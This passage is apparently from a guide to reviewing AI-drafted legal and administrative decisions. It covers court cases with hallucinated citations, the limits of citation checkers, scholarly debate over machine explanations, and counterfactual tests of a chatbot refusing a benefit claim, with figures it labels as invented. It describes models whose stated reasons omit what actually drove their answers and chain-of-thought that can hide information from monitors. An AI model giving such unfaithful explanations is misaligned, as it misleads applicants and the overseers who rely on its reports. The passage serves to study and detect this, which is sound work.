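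If bad citations cluster in a few drafts, fewer drafts are faulty and spot checks are more likely to catch each one, even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose that 94 of every 100 drafts have no bad citations, and that in the other six, half of the 20 citations are bad. Then 97% of citations are still sound, but only 6% of drafts are faulty, instead of the 46% expected if errors were independent. A supervisor who checks three random citations in a faulty draft will find a bad one about 89% of the time, compared with 15% if the draft had only one.

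When errors cluster, one bad citation makes others in the draft more likely. In the clustered example, a supervisor who finds one should expect about nine of the other 19 to be bad as well, whereas if errors were independent, finding one would not change the odds for the rest. She should therefore check the whole draft, including the facts, rather than correct the one fault and send the letter. Nobody knows how strongly errors cluster in municipal drafts, so neither 46% nor 6% is a forecast.

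### How false material got past several readers

**Judge Wingate's order.** On 20 July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the appeals court later found that the order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the case. It also found that the order cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record, attributed to the statute four phrases that are not in it, and claimed without evidence that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes. Anyone who had compared the order with the complaint, the statute and the list of declarations would have found most of these errors without doing any legal research.

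Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) quotes a letter in which Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity. The court had published an early draft that skipped his chambers' usual reviews, including the use of cite-checking tools. Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors. The state's lawyers asked for a correction two days after the order, and Wingate replaced the order the next day.

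The replacement was also faulty because it still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals court decision. The newspaper Mississippi Today reported within days that no such case appeared to exist, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) noted. Wingate nevertheless incorporated the replacement order into a longer-lasting injunction in August, which brought the fake case into a second ruling. The Fifth Circuit appeals court took up the fake citation at oral argument the following year, according to its opinion as quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan blog post. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, No. 25-60496, the court vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge, without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

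The first order went out because nobody compared it with the file. After so many errors, somebody should have looked up every remaining citation, but nobody did. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases from Westlaw. The printing rule should prevent another fake citation like *Cousins*, because staff would find no case to print. It would not have caught the false plaintiffs or declarations, which only a second clerk checking the draft against the file would find.

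On 10 June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Georgia Court of Appeals found that a trial court's order relied on at least one hallucinated case. The order refused to dismiss lawsuits in which three former employees accused a school district of race discrimination. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted it, and the trial judge signed it. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the passage from the appeal ruling, which also lists misquoted cases, federal law that didn't apply and binding Georgia precedent that the order ignored. The appeal judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of these errors.

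The trial judge had failed to check a draft written by someone with an interest in the result. Looking up the citations would have exposed the fake case, but finding the omitted precedent required researching the legal question itself. The school district's arguments would have been a sensible place to start, because the losing side has the strongest reason to cite whatever the winner's draft leaves out.

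Georgia's judges had received a warning a month earlier. *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026) is the state supreme court's ruling in a murder case where a prosecutor had largely prepared the order denying a new trial. The supreme court identified nine citations in the order that were fake or didn't support the point. The prosecutor at first said she didn't believe they had been in the version she submitted. She later acknowledged using AI for her briefs and the proposed order without verifying the citations, and listed twelve more bad ones in her briefs. The supreme court told the trial judge to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared.

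One trial judge in Georgia responded with Emadi (2026), *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the certification of citations in briefs and proposed orders. A certificate may make lawyers more careful, but a judge who accepts it instead of looking up the cases is still relying on the drafter.

**The Johannesburg judgment.** An acting judge of the Johannesburg High Court ordered that two children stay at their private school while their father pursued an appeal. Shortly before the appeal hearing, the father's lawyers sent the court a list of faulty references in the judgment. The mother's lawyers, a senior librarian at the Johannesburg Society of Advocates and a court researcher all agreed that the list was accurate.

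In *FJL v TGO*, Judge Wright (2026) upheld the order and declined to discuss AI, and Judge Mahosi agreed. Judge Opperman set out the faults in a separate opinion. She counted 11, although her table has 12 rows. Only one row concerns a case that does not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*. Eight concern wrong references for real cases, and three concern quotations that are wrong or that belong wholly or partly to another judgment. The acting judge had also credited some of the references to the mother's junior lawyer, who had never supplied them. He could have found nearly all of these faults by opening the references, and the mistaken credit by rereading the lawyer's written argument.

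Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She reconsidered the school order under real authorities and reached the same result. This method seems right, because a checker can show that a source is false without knowing what produced it, and a wrong reference is just as useless to the reader when a person made the mistake.

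Courts disagree about how a false source affects a decision. Opperman quotes a ruling of 2 July 2026 in which India's Supreme Court said that judges must set a decision aside even if "an iota" of hallucinated material enters it. In the Johannesburg case, the father's own lawyers accepted that the faults did not make the order void. The Indian rule is simple to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check. But it could undo a correct decision because of one false reference that did not affect the outcome, and in a case like the Johannesburg one, that could force the children through another hearing.

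Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on public events, recommended in October 2025 that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa. In a written report to the group on 24 October, West Midlands Police said that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham in November 2023. There was no such match, as the press widely reported. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, writes in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that someone he interviewed in the force told him the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search.

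The chief constable had told Cooke that the force used no AI for the report. According to The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, he later apologised to MPs and said he had believed the match came from a Google search. Either way, an officer could have checked it against West Ham's past fixtures in a minute or two. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. Icke's *'Political pressure' may have led to ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports a parliamentary committee's conclusion that the force had failed to carry out "even basic due diligence".

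The false match did not by itself cause the ban. The advisory group had already recommended the ban on 16 October, after a briefing that did not include the match, although the chair later asked for the written report as the basis for reconsidering the ban. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and links only the false match to AI. An arguably worse one was the police's claim that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river" in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. An officer checking only the AI-generated claims would have missed this error.

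In all four cases, opposing lawyers, journalists or appeal judges from outside the office that issued the document exposed at least some of the faults. Parent A may have nobody like that. The municipality is both the other party and the author of the decision, no newspaper will read the letter, and an appeals board will see it only if Parent A complains. An invented ruling could therefore survive much longer in a municipal decision than in a federal court's. Municipal decisions can contain such errors. *Ghost authorities* (Hugo and Poshodi, 2026) describes a disciplinary ruling in a South African municipality that cited non-existent cases.

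### What automated citation checkers miss

A program can do some of this work. The simplest kind extracts the citations from a draft and looks for each in a database. A better one also checks that the case name matches the reference and that the quotation matches the original text. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) describes Pelaikan, a checker offered by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. According to the AFP report in The Straits Times, he cannot guarantee that his tool will not make mistakes.

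Such a program would flag *Lubbe* and *Cousins* at once, and probably most of the wrong references in the Johannesburg judgment. It might well miss two of them, where the acting judge cited *Knoop v Gupta* for points that the cited judgment doesn't discuss. Two judgments have that name, and he gave the reference for the wrong one. Because the name and the reference both lead to a real case, only someone who reads it will notice the mistake.

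A program that reads a case and assesses whether it supports the draft's proposition usually needs another LLM, which can also make mistakes. It is still better than asking the original chatbot to answer from memory, because it works from the real text. But citation checkers don't check facts, and most of the errors in Wingate's first order were not in citations. These checkers also won't find a ruling that the draft never mentions.

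Suppose the errors in the hypothetical 20-citation draft come in the proportions that LawDistrict found. A program that catches every invented case and nothing else reduces the chance of at least one bad citation from 46% to about 25%. If it also catches every false quotation, about 15% of drafts will still misrepresent a real case. These drafts will come with a clean report, so a busy caseworker may conclude that nothing is left to check.

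### What the public count of hallucinations measures

Charlotin also maintains the best-known list of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases on it as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't show how often chatbots or lawyers get citations wrong. Charlotin explains that it covers cases in which generative AI produced hallucinated content, not all fake citations. He also includes some cases in which the court did not confirm that AI was used. Other people send him cases, so countries with attentive contributors and searchable judgments will probably be over-represented. Calculating an error rate would also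 require knowing how many filings were written with AI and turned out fine, and nobody knows that number.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Legal Reader reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. The fall might mean that lawyers check more carefully or that tools have improved. It might also mean only that judges have stopped remarking on fake citations and that recent cases are not yet on the list.

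The list's biggest gap for someone who checks official decisions is that it mainly records what parties submit to courts. Only about 20 of the 1,492 American entries name neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and those include experts and prosecutors as well as judges. An invented ruling in a municipal letter gets onto the list only if someone challenges the letter and a court or tribunal then comments on it.

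### Error rates of legal research tools

Measuring a tool's hallucination rate requires asking it a fixed set of questions and checking every answer. The standard reference is a study of leading AI legal research products by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025. UNC Law Library cites it for hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. These products search a legal database before they answer, so the study showed that such a search does not eliminate hallucinations.

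The figures are now mainly of historical interest because Magesh and colleagues first released their results in 2024, and vendors have since replaced the underlying models. The rates also refer to answers, not individual citations, and include answers that cite a real source for something it doesn't support, so 17% can't be used in the formula for 20 citations.

Comparable figures for 2026 products are hard to find, and court records show only that the errors continue. Vaquill AI reports that in *Farris*, a federal appeals case from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the judges warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. Of the 117 American entries in Charlotin's list that involve a lawyer and name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. We can't infer from this that one product is safer than another without knowing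 how many lawyers use each.

A municipality can measure its own tool instead. Suppose a lawyer checks 100 random citations, each from a different draft because errors cluster within drafts, and finds nothing wrong. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That is the rate in the invented example, where 46% of drafts with 20 citations contained at least one bad citation. Finding no errors in 100 citations is therefore not enough to justify letting caseworkers skip the look-up.

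## Checking that the reasons justify the decision

A draft can cite the right statute and quote the consultant accurately without explaining to Parent A why she lost. After confirming that the sources and facts are real, the caseworker has to check whether the refusal follows from them.

### Taking a refusal apart

The Danish administrative law textbook *Forvaltningsret* (Rønsholdt, 2006) divides a decision into the rule, the facts and the step that joins them. Section 24 of the Danish Public Administration Act, which sets out what reasons must contain, mentions only the rule and the facts. Rønsholdt treats the joining step as implied, because reasons are supposed to explain the result. Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public authorities, has asked for an adequate explanation of why a decision has exactly the content it has.

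The reviewer starts with the rule, which the authority has to name precisely. The University of Copenhagen once printed the relevant regulations on the back of its rejection letters. The ombudsman found this inadequate, because applicants must be able to tell at once which provisions apply to them. Parent A's case falls under section 87 of the Child's Act, which contains several conditions. One failed condition is enough for a refusal, so the reviewer needs to know which one the municipality relies on. If the municipality finds only that the illness is not serious, it still has to consider whether there is a substantial and permanent impairment, which is the other way to qualify.

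If the result depends on how the authority reads a word, the authority has to identify the word and explain its reading. An unusual reading needs more argument. The ombudsman criticised a social committee for not properly explaining its unusually narrow reading of the statute when it refused to help someone get a typewriter. A caseworker who treats one year as an absolute minimum for a "long-term" illness departs from the ministry's guidance and would need the same kind of argument.

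The decision needs only a brief account of the facts, and one line may be enough for anything the applicant supplied herself. According to Rønsholdt, the authority has to write more when the facts are complex, uncertain or disputed. If two doctors disagree about the girl, the reviewer looks for an explanation of why the municipality believed one of them. The ombudsman has said that an appeals board for exams can't simply refer to the different versions of events in the case.

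To check the joining step, the reviewer can list each condition that the municipality says was not met and, next to it, the fact meant to show this. If a condition has no fact next to it, the decision lacks a reason, however long the letter is.

Some rules are too vague to settle a case by themselves. Repeating the wording of such a rule doesn't explain the decision, so the authority must give its main considerations and, depending on the case, how much weight it gave each one.

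Finally, the reviewer reads the application alongside the letter, because the letter does not show which arguments the authority ignored. Danish authorities have no general duty to answer every argument, but they should normally address the relevant ones. In one case, an appeals board refused a sterilisation because contraception was possible. The applicant's representative had explained at length why contraception was useless for this person, and the ombudsman found that the board had not explained why the possibility of contraception was decisive.

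### A fluent paragraph that fails

In this hypothetical example, Parent A wrote in her application that her daughter wakes in pain most nights and has missed 31 days of school since January. The caseworker has removed the invented ruling and corrected the misreading of the hospital letter, and the chatbot has produced a new draft.

> The municipality has carefully considered your application under section 87 of the Child's Act. Your daughter has had an inflammatory joint disease since January and is receiving treatment, which the consultant expects to take eight months. We understand that this is a demanding time for your family. Under the Act, an illness must be serious as well as chronic or long-term, and a serious illness is one with grave consequences in daily life. A diagnosis alone does not decide the matter. The municipality has made an overall assessment of all the information in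 the case, including the hospital's letter of 4 May, and finds that your daughter's illness is not serious within the meaning of the Act. We therefore refuse your application.

Every source is real, the account of the consultant's letter is accurate and the definition of "serious" comes from the ministry's guidance. But the definition depends on the girl's daily life, and the paragraph contains no facts about it. The words "overall assessment" appear where the reason should be. The draft also does not address the bad nights, the missed school days or the possibility of an impairment.

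The reviewer can show this gap with two quick tests. If she replaces "an inflammatory joint disease" with "asthma", the paragraph makes just as much sense. If she changes the finding to "is serious", nothing earlier in the paragraph contradicts it. The reasons fit both outcomes equally well, so they can't explain why the municipality chose one of them.

In a better letter, the caseworker might write that the girl dresses and walks without help, that most of the 31 missed days were for hospital appointments that have now ended, and that the municipality does not regard the remaining problems as grave. Parent A might think this is wrong, but she could answer it, for example with the school's attendance record. If the file lacks this information, the caseworker has to ask the parent, the school or the hospital for it before she can write such a letter. Asking the chatbot to strengthen the reasoning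 is risky, because it may invent a plausible detail about the girl's mornings.

### Legal and causal explanation

Scholars disagree about whether this check is enough when a machine has helped make the decision. Jacob Livingston Slosser, Henrik Palmer Olsen and Thomas Hildebrandt defend the check in Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022). They distinguish a causal explanation, which describes the process that produced a decision, from a legal explanation, which connects the decision to its basis in law.

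Their argument starts from the opacity of the human brain. When a caseworker refuses an application, nobody asks how her brain is built, which thoughts mattered most or how she overcame her biases. The applicant is told the legal basis for the decision and can use it to appeal, and this ability to challenge the decision is what protects the applicant. A mathematical description of a model would be no more useful for an appeal than a scan of the caseworker's brain. They conclude that machines should give reasons to the same standard as humans, "no more, no less". Critics call this the argument from universal inscrutability, because it treats people and machines as equally closed to inspection.

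The argument is convincing for brain scans and model parameters. A complete record of the calculations behind Parent A's refusal would contain billions of numbers, and she could not learn from them why her daughter's illness doesn't count as serious. A single standard also makes it harder for the municipality to blame the software, because the municipality remains fully responsible for the decision and has to answer questions about it in ordinary language.

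But the human standard could mean what the law requires or what authorities usually send. According to the Verfassungsblog post, a refused applicant would usually get boilerplate text with the rules and a statement that her information did not fit the criteria "or some similarly vague language". The failed paragraph about Parent A's daughter would fit that description. Like many of the municipal decisions the Danish appeals board reviewed, it would not meet the ombudsman's standard. A machine that matched ordinary practice could therefore produce many unlawful letters.

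The authors acknowledge part of this problem when they concede that their approach may lock in institutions' current reluctance to go into detail. They also limit it to areas with many similar written cases, including some benefits, and say it is less clear that explanations can work the same way in harder cases. Parent A's claim is a benefit application, but whether an illness has grave consequences for a particular child may be a harder question than it appears on the form.

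### Reasons that somebody actually considered

Sarid and Ben-Zvi make the best-developed objection in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*. They agree that brain chemistry is irrelevant, but they think the choice between brain chemistry and legal justification leaves out a third possibility, the reasons a person acted on.

They illustrate this with someone who refuses a piece of cake because she is lactose intolerant and wrongly believes it contains milk. That belief is her motivating reason, the consideration she took to favour her action. She has no normative reason, because nothing about the actual cake counts against eating it. A caseworker who refuses Parent A because she believes in the invented ruling 999-24 is in the same position. Conversely, a letter can contain a good justification that nobody considered before refusing.

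Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons. Their main example is *Department of Commerce v New York*, in which the US Supreme Court reviewed the commerce secretary's decision to put a citizenship question in the 2020 census. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". The court accepted that the secretary could reasonably have chosen to ask the question, but sent the matter back because the evidence did not match the reason he had given. A reviewer who checked only whether the stated reason could support the decision would have missed that mismatch.

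The case is unusual because, as Sarid and Ben-Zvi note, US courts look behind an agency's official record only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". They also concede that people give false reasons, sometimes without knowing it. In their view, an occasional false answer does not make human reasoning inscrutable, because we can still question officials, and lawyers can criticise the answers since lawyers and officials think in broadly the same way.

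They also reject the idea that an agency can satisfy the duty by explaining how its system was designed. They imagine an official who refuses a benefit and, when asked why, explains only how she was appointed and what she does to avoid bias. Her answer may be true and informative, but the applicant still doesn't know why the benefit was refused. A municipality would do the same if it answered Parent A with a description of its chatbot's training data and test results.

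The objection applies less directly to chatbot drafts than to the algorithms Sarid and Ben-Zvi are writing about. Nobody can independently verify those algorithms' predictions, such as a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. But a caseworker can verify a drafted argument about section 87 by comparing it with the law and the file. If she does this, finds the argument right and would have changed the result had she found it wrong, the reasons have become hers, even though a machine wrote them first. If she signs without reading, nobody has considered them. Whether the reasons are hers therefore depends on what she did between receiving the draft and signing it, which a reader can't tell from a polished letter.

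### The institution's reasons

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in their reply *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, deny that a justification has to come from somebody's motivation. An AI system may have no motives and still produce reasons that justify a decision. If it does this as well as people do, they argue, only the quality of those reasons matters. A human official's motives are hidden anyway, and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies her decision.

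Slosser and Olsen add that reasons are meant to justify a decision, not to explain the person who made it. If motivation matters at all, it is the institution's. An official who answers questions about a refusal has to reconstruct why the municipality refused, and her private feelings are irrelevant. They also argue that people tend to fit explanations to their decisions afterwards, and that this weakness is one of the main reasons legal systems made decisions reviewable.

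Slosser and Olsen overstate the objection when they present it as a claim that black box AI should not be used for legal decisions. Sarid and Ben-Zvi claim only that using inscrutable algorithms has a moral downside, which faster and more accurate decisions may often outweigh.

The point about institutions is a good one, but it does not settle the question of motive. Sarid and Ben-Zvi had already accepted that agencies give official reasons, which they regard as a way of presenting motivating reasons rather than a separate kind of reason. An institution can also misstate its own reasons. Suppose a manager has told caseworkers to refuse every claim for an illness expected to last less than a year, and the caseworkers write in every letter that the illness is not serious. The municipality's reason is then the manager's instruction, whatever any caseworker privately thinks, and the letters leave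 it out. An instruction in an email is also much easier to investigate than a state of mind, so focusing on institutions makes it easier to check whether stated reasons are genuine and does not justify skipping that check.

The tendency to fit explanations afterwards is also evidence against their conclusion. If people already do this, a reviewer who judges only the quality of the text will reward those who do it best, and an LLM can write an explanation for either outcome in seconds.

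### Truthful reasons in Danish law

Danish law fits poorly with the view that only the quality of the reasons matters. Slosser and Olsen themselves accept that Danish authorities must give truthful reasons. Rønsholdt describes a case, reported in 2004, in which a police chief based a decision on a government circular without citing it. The circular was not the correct legal basis, but the ombudsman said he should still have cited it, because reasons must be "subjectively correct", meaning that they must give the authority's actual grounds for the decision.

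This result makes sense as protection for the person affected, though it would be odd if only the quality of the justification mattered, since citing the wrong circular makes the reasons worse. Someone who can see that the police chief relied on the wrong circular can appeal on that ground. If the chief had searched for a better rule afterwards and cited that instead, the letter would have looked sounder and the mistake would have been harder to find.

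Parent A's case raises the same problem. Suppose the caseworker refused the claim because of the invented one-year rule. When she discovers that ruling 999-24 doesn't exist, she asks the chatbot for other grounds and gets a specific, accurate paragraph on why the illness isn't serious. The new letter might pass every test of legal sufficiency. But if nobody has reconsidered the claim, the letter isn't truthful, because the municipality's actual reason for refusing was duration.

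Officials often reach a provisional view before writing their reasons, and they sometimes change their minds when they can't justify it. A justification written after the result can therefore be truthful, but only if someone with the power to change the result has examined the claim again on the new ground. In this example, the caseworker would have to set the refusal aside, look at the evidence about the girl's daily life and be ready to grant the claim. If she still thinks the illness isn't serious, she can honestly give that as the reason.

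The meaning of "subjectively correct" is less clear when no person applied a rule. The police chief had applied a rule, however wrong, and could have named it. A caseworker who signs a draft unread may have no ground for a refusal except the chatbot's recommendation. The 2004 case does not settle what she should write in the letter, but presenting the chatbot's argument as the municipality's own assessment would be hard to defend as truthful.

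### What machine explanations cannot do

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons: to improve decisions, to support the right to a hearing and an appeal, to respect people as rational agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They argue that machine-generated explanations fail at the first three and do well at the last.

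Their most persuasive argument is that writing reasons improves decisions. It makes officials check themselves, partly because they worry about what colleagues or an appeals board will think. A model has no reputation to protect, and an explanation generated after its prediction doesn't improve that prediction. A well-written letter from a model doesn't make up for the loss of this self-checking, though less is lost if the caseworker works through the reasons before she signs.

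The argument about appeals applies less well to today's chatbots. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mostly have in mind technical tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output and shows the result in charts that few laypeople could use. A chatbot writes in ordinary sentences, and Parent A could base an appeal on a specific, honest explanation whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The researchers' other doubt, about the reliability of generated explanations, still stands, because experiments have shown that a model's stated reasoning can misrepresent what produced its answer.

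They mostly raise questions about respect for people as rational agents. They say that a machine cannot express a decision-maker's own agency, and doubt whether it can acknowledge the humanity of the person affected. These concerns matter most if nobody takes responsibility for the letter. If a caseworker has understood and adopted the reasons, Parent A is still dealing with a person who can answer her.

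The remaining function of reasons is to give a decision authority, and it is dangerous when they succeed. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research on placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but add no information. They report that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with one. The failed paragraph about Parent A's daughter is close to a placebic explanation. It might persuade Parent A not to appeal even though it contains nothing she could appeal against.

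### When several outcomes are defensible

A good text is least reliable as evidence of a good decision when the law allows several outcomes. Suppose the municipality now accepts that the girl's illness qualifies, but pays Parent A for 10 hours a week when she had asked for 20. It must still give her reasons, because she did not get everything she asked for. Rønsholdt cites a case in which the tax authority lowered its valuation of a car from 53,000 to 43,000 kroner. The ombudsman held that the owner had not got everything he wanted, because he had asked for an even lower figure.

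A chatbot could use the same file to write a sensible letter justifying 10, 15 or 20 hours. The 10-hour letter might stress the girl's gradual return to school, and the 20-hour letter might stress the bad nights that leave her parent unfit for work in the morning. Both are relevant considerations. A reviewer who finds the 10-hour letter convincing learns that 10 hours can be defended, but not whether anybody considered 15.

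An invented calculation shows how much the evidence can weaken. Suppose a municipality properly weighs the relevant considerations in 80% of its decisions, and a chatbot can write a convincing letter for 95% of these. Under a strict rule, it can do so for only 30% of the other decisions, because most of them plainly conflict with the law. A reviewer who reads a convincing letter should then raise her confidence that the municipality weighed the considerations properly from 80% to

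(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

or 93%. Under a rule that leaves wide discretion, the chatbot might manage a convincing letter for 90% of the other decisions. With 0.9 in place of 0.3, her confidence rises only to 81%, so reading the letter has told her almost nothing.

The reviewer can learn more by asking the caseworker why the municipality did not choose 15 hours. If the caseworker can connect the 10 hours to specific tasks in the file, such as physiotherapy twice a week and help on mornings when the girl's joints are stiff, far fewer other figures will fit the same reasons. Parent A can then dispute the list, for instance by pointing out that it omits help at night. If the caseworker can only answer that 10 hours seemed appropriate after an overall assessment, the reviewer should send the decision back, even if every sentence in the letter is true.

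## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

When a reviewer asks a caseworker why the municipality did not choose 15 hours, the caseworker can try to remember. A chatbot will also answer, probably more fluently, but it produces the answer the same way it produced the draft, by continuing text. That text now includes the draft and the reviewer's question. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Sarkar calls this "simply another execution of the language model". The explanation may be right, but the model has no record of its earlier calculations to look up.

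Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer, and its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems or how closely it resembles human reasoning. They find that LLM explanations are highly plausible but that their faithfulness is questionable. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) show in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the European right to an explanation is worded too broadly to settle whether a litigant can demand a faithful explanation or a plausible one.

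A reviewer can rarely reject a plausible explanation on the basis of a single letter. If the chatbot writes that it refused Parent A's claim because her daughter's illness is not serious, this implies that it would have granted the claim for a serious illness. The reviewer cannot check that from the letter, because the file describes only one child. The refusal is also consistent with other explanations, such as how long the illness will last.

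### Where a machine's explanation comes from

A requested explanation is the text a chatbot writes when someone asks why it gave an answer. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which an LLM classifies cases by whether they are grounded in law and then gives reasons. Reasons written after a classification cannot have produced it, but they may correctly describe what led to it.

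A chain of reasoning is text that a model generates before its answer. Some chatbots show it to the user, often only in summary. The model continues from this text, so the text can affect the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways the text can still mislead. The prompt may already have determined the answer, so that the reasoning only rationalises it. The model may need the extra computation that writing more text provides, without the words reflecting that computation. Or the exact choice of words may carry information that the model uses but a human reader can't see.

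Technical attribution methods such as LIME don't rely on the model's own account. LIME changes parts of the input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model that estimates how much each part mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that such methods require a lot of computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that only specialists can use methods that examine a model's internal workings. A municipality that rents a chatbot usually can't look inside it, but it can still change the input and see how the output changes, as LIME does.

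### A test on Parent A's file

In this invented example, the municipality has saved the prompt that led to the refusal of Parent A's claim. The prompt contains section 87, the ministry's guidance, the file, and an instruction to decide the claim and write the letter. An analyst first runs the unchanged prompt 100 times, each in a new conversation. The chatbot refuses the claim 62 times and grants it 38 times. The stated reason in every refusal is that the illness is not serious.

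She has to measure this ordinary variation before she changes anything. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree about 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38), so if she changed one detail, ran the prompt once and saw the refusal become an award, she would learn almost nothing about whether the detail caused the change.

She then makes one change at a time, always starting from the original file, and runs each version 100 times.

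| Version of the file (invented figures) | Refusals in 100 runs | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | |
| One sentence reworded, same meaning | 64 | +2 |
| Applicant is the girl's father instead of her mother | 79 | +17 |
| Effects on the girl's daily life made plainly grave | 58 | −4 |
| Treatment lasts 18 months instead of eight | 15 | −47 |
| Note added: "The team leader expects a refusal" | 90 | +28 |

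LLMs can react to changes as small as a missing comma, so the analyst needs to know how much harmless rewording alone changes the result. Here it adds two refusals, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The applicant's sex is legally irrelevant because section 87 covers mothers and fathers alike, so it should make no difference to the result. The refusal rate rises from 62% to 79%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 5 to 29 percentage points. The applicant's sex probably affects the result, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If none of the letters mentions the applicant's sex, their explanations omit a factor that probably affected the result.

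According to the letters, the illness is not serious. The analyst changes this relevant detail by rewriting the file so that the girl cannot walk or dress without help and has missed 90 days of school. If seriousness decided the claim, most of the refusals should disappear, but 58 remain.

This result alone does not refute the letters, because a refusal can have two grounds, each sufficient on its own. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from American public housing. A family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact bars it from admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained the refusal by the assets alone. That reason was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

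When the treatment became longer and nothing else changed, the refusals fell from 62 to 15, so most of them depended on duration, which the letters never gave as a reason. To qualify, the girl's illness must be serious and also long-term or chronic, so the model might have refused on both grounds and mentioned only one. That can't explain most of the refusals, because a lack of seriousness would still have been enough to refuse after the treatment became longer. The model apparently repeated the caseworker's earlier mistake of treating the length of the treatment as the length of the illness.

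The housing example also suggests a simple precaution of asking the chatbot for every ground of refusal. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including three for American benefits. When several grounds applied, the five most advanced models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave explanations that covered enough of them to make a different outcome possible 92% to 99% of the time. Weaker models did much worse, and asking for every rule helped all the open models that had room to improve.

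**An added cue.** The team leader's note raises the number of refusals to 90, and four of those 90 letters mention it. About 62 of the cases would have been refused without the note and about 28 would not, but the analyst can't tell which are which. Even if all four mentions are among the 28, about 24 letters omit the factor that turned an award into a refusal.

A hundred runs are enough to detect only large effects. She would need roughly 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points. If she tries 20 irrelevant details and none affects the answer, there is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. She should repeat any surprising result with fresh runs before she reports it.

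### Changing the audience or the source

AlgorithmWatch's prompt experiments are small-scale tests of this kind with real chatbots. In the test on AI regulation, the chatbot said the evidence favoured opposite positions depending on which politician's office would read the reply. Both emails had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties, which is common advice for writing prompts, but this did not prevent the reversal. Such reversals did not happen every time, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the prompt was asking it to support a particular view.

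AlgorithmWatch published the two replies without saying how often each conclusion came up in repeated runs, so a reader can't tell whether the reversal was more than ordinary variation between runs. The politician's name and the views in the email both differed between the two prompts. To separate their effects, a tester would need four prompts, combining each name with each set of views.

In the test on nuclear power, the model rated an argument lower when the testers changed its source, and it gave the source as a reason. It wrote that the attribution to the Swiss Energy Foundation "severely undermines the argument's credibility", because the foundation opposes nuclear power. This is more reassuring, since readers could see the reasoning even if they disagreed with it. In the published extracts on regulation, by contrast, the chatbot presented both conclusions as assessments of the evidence.

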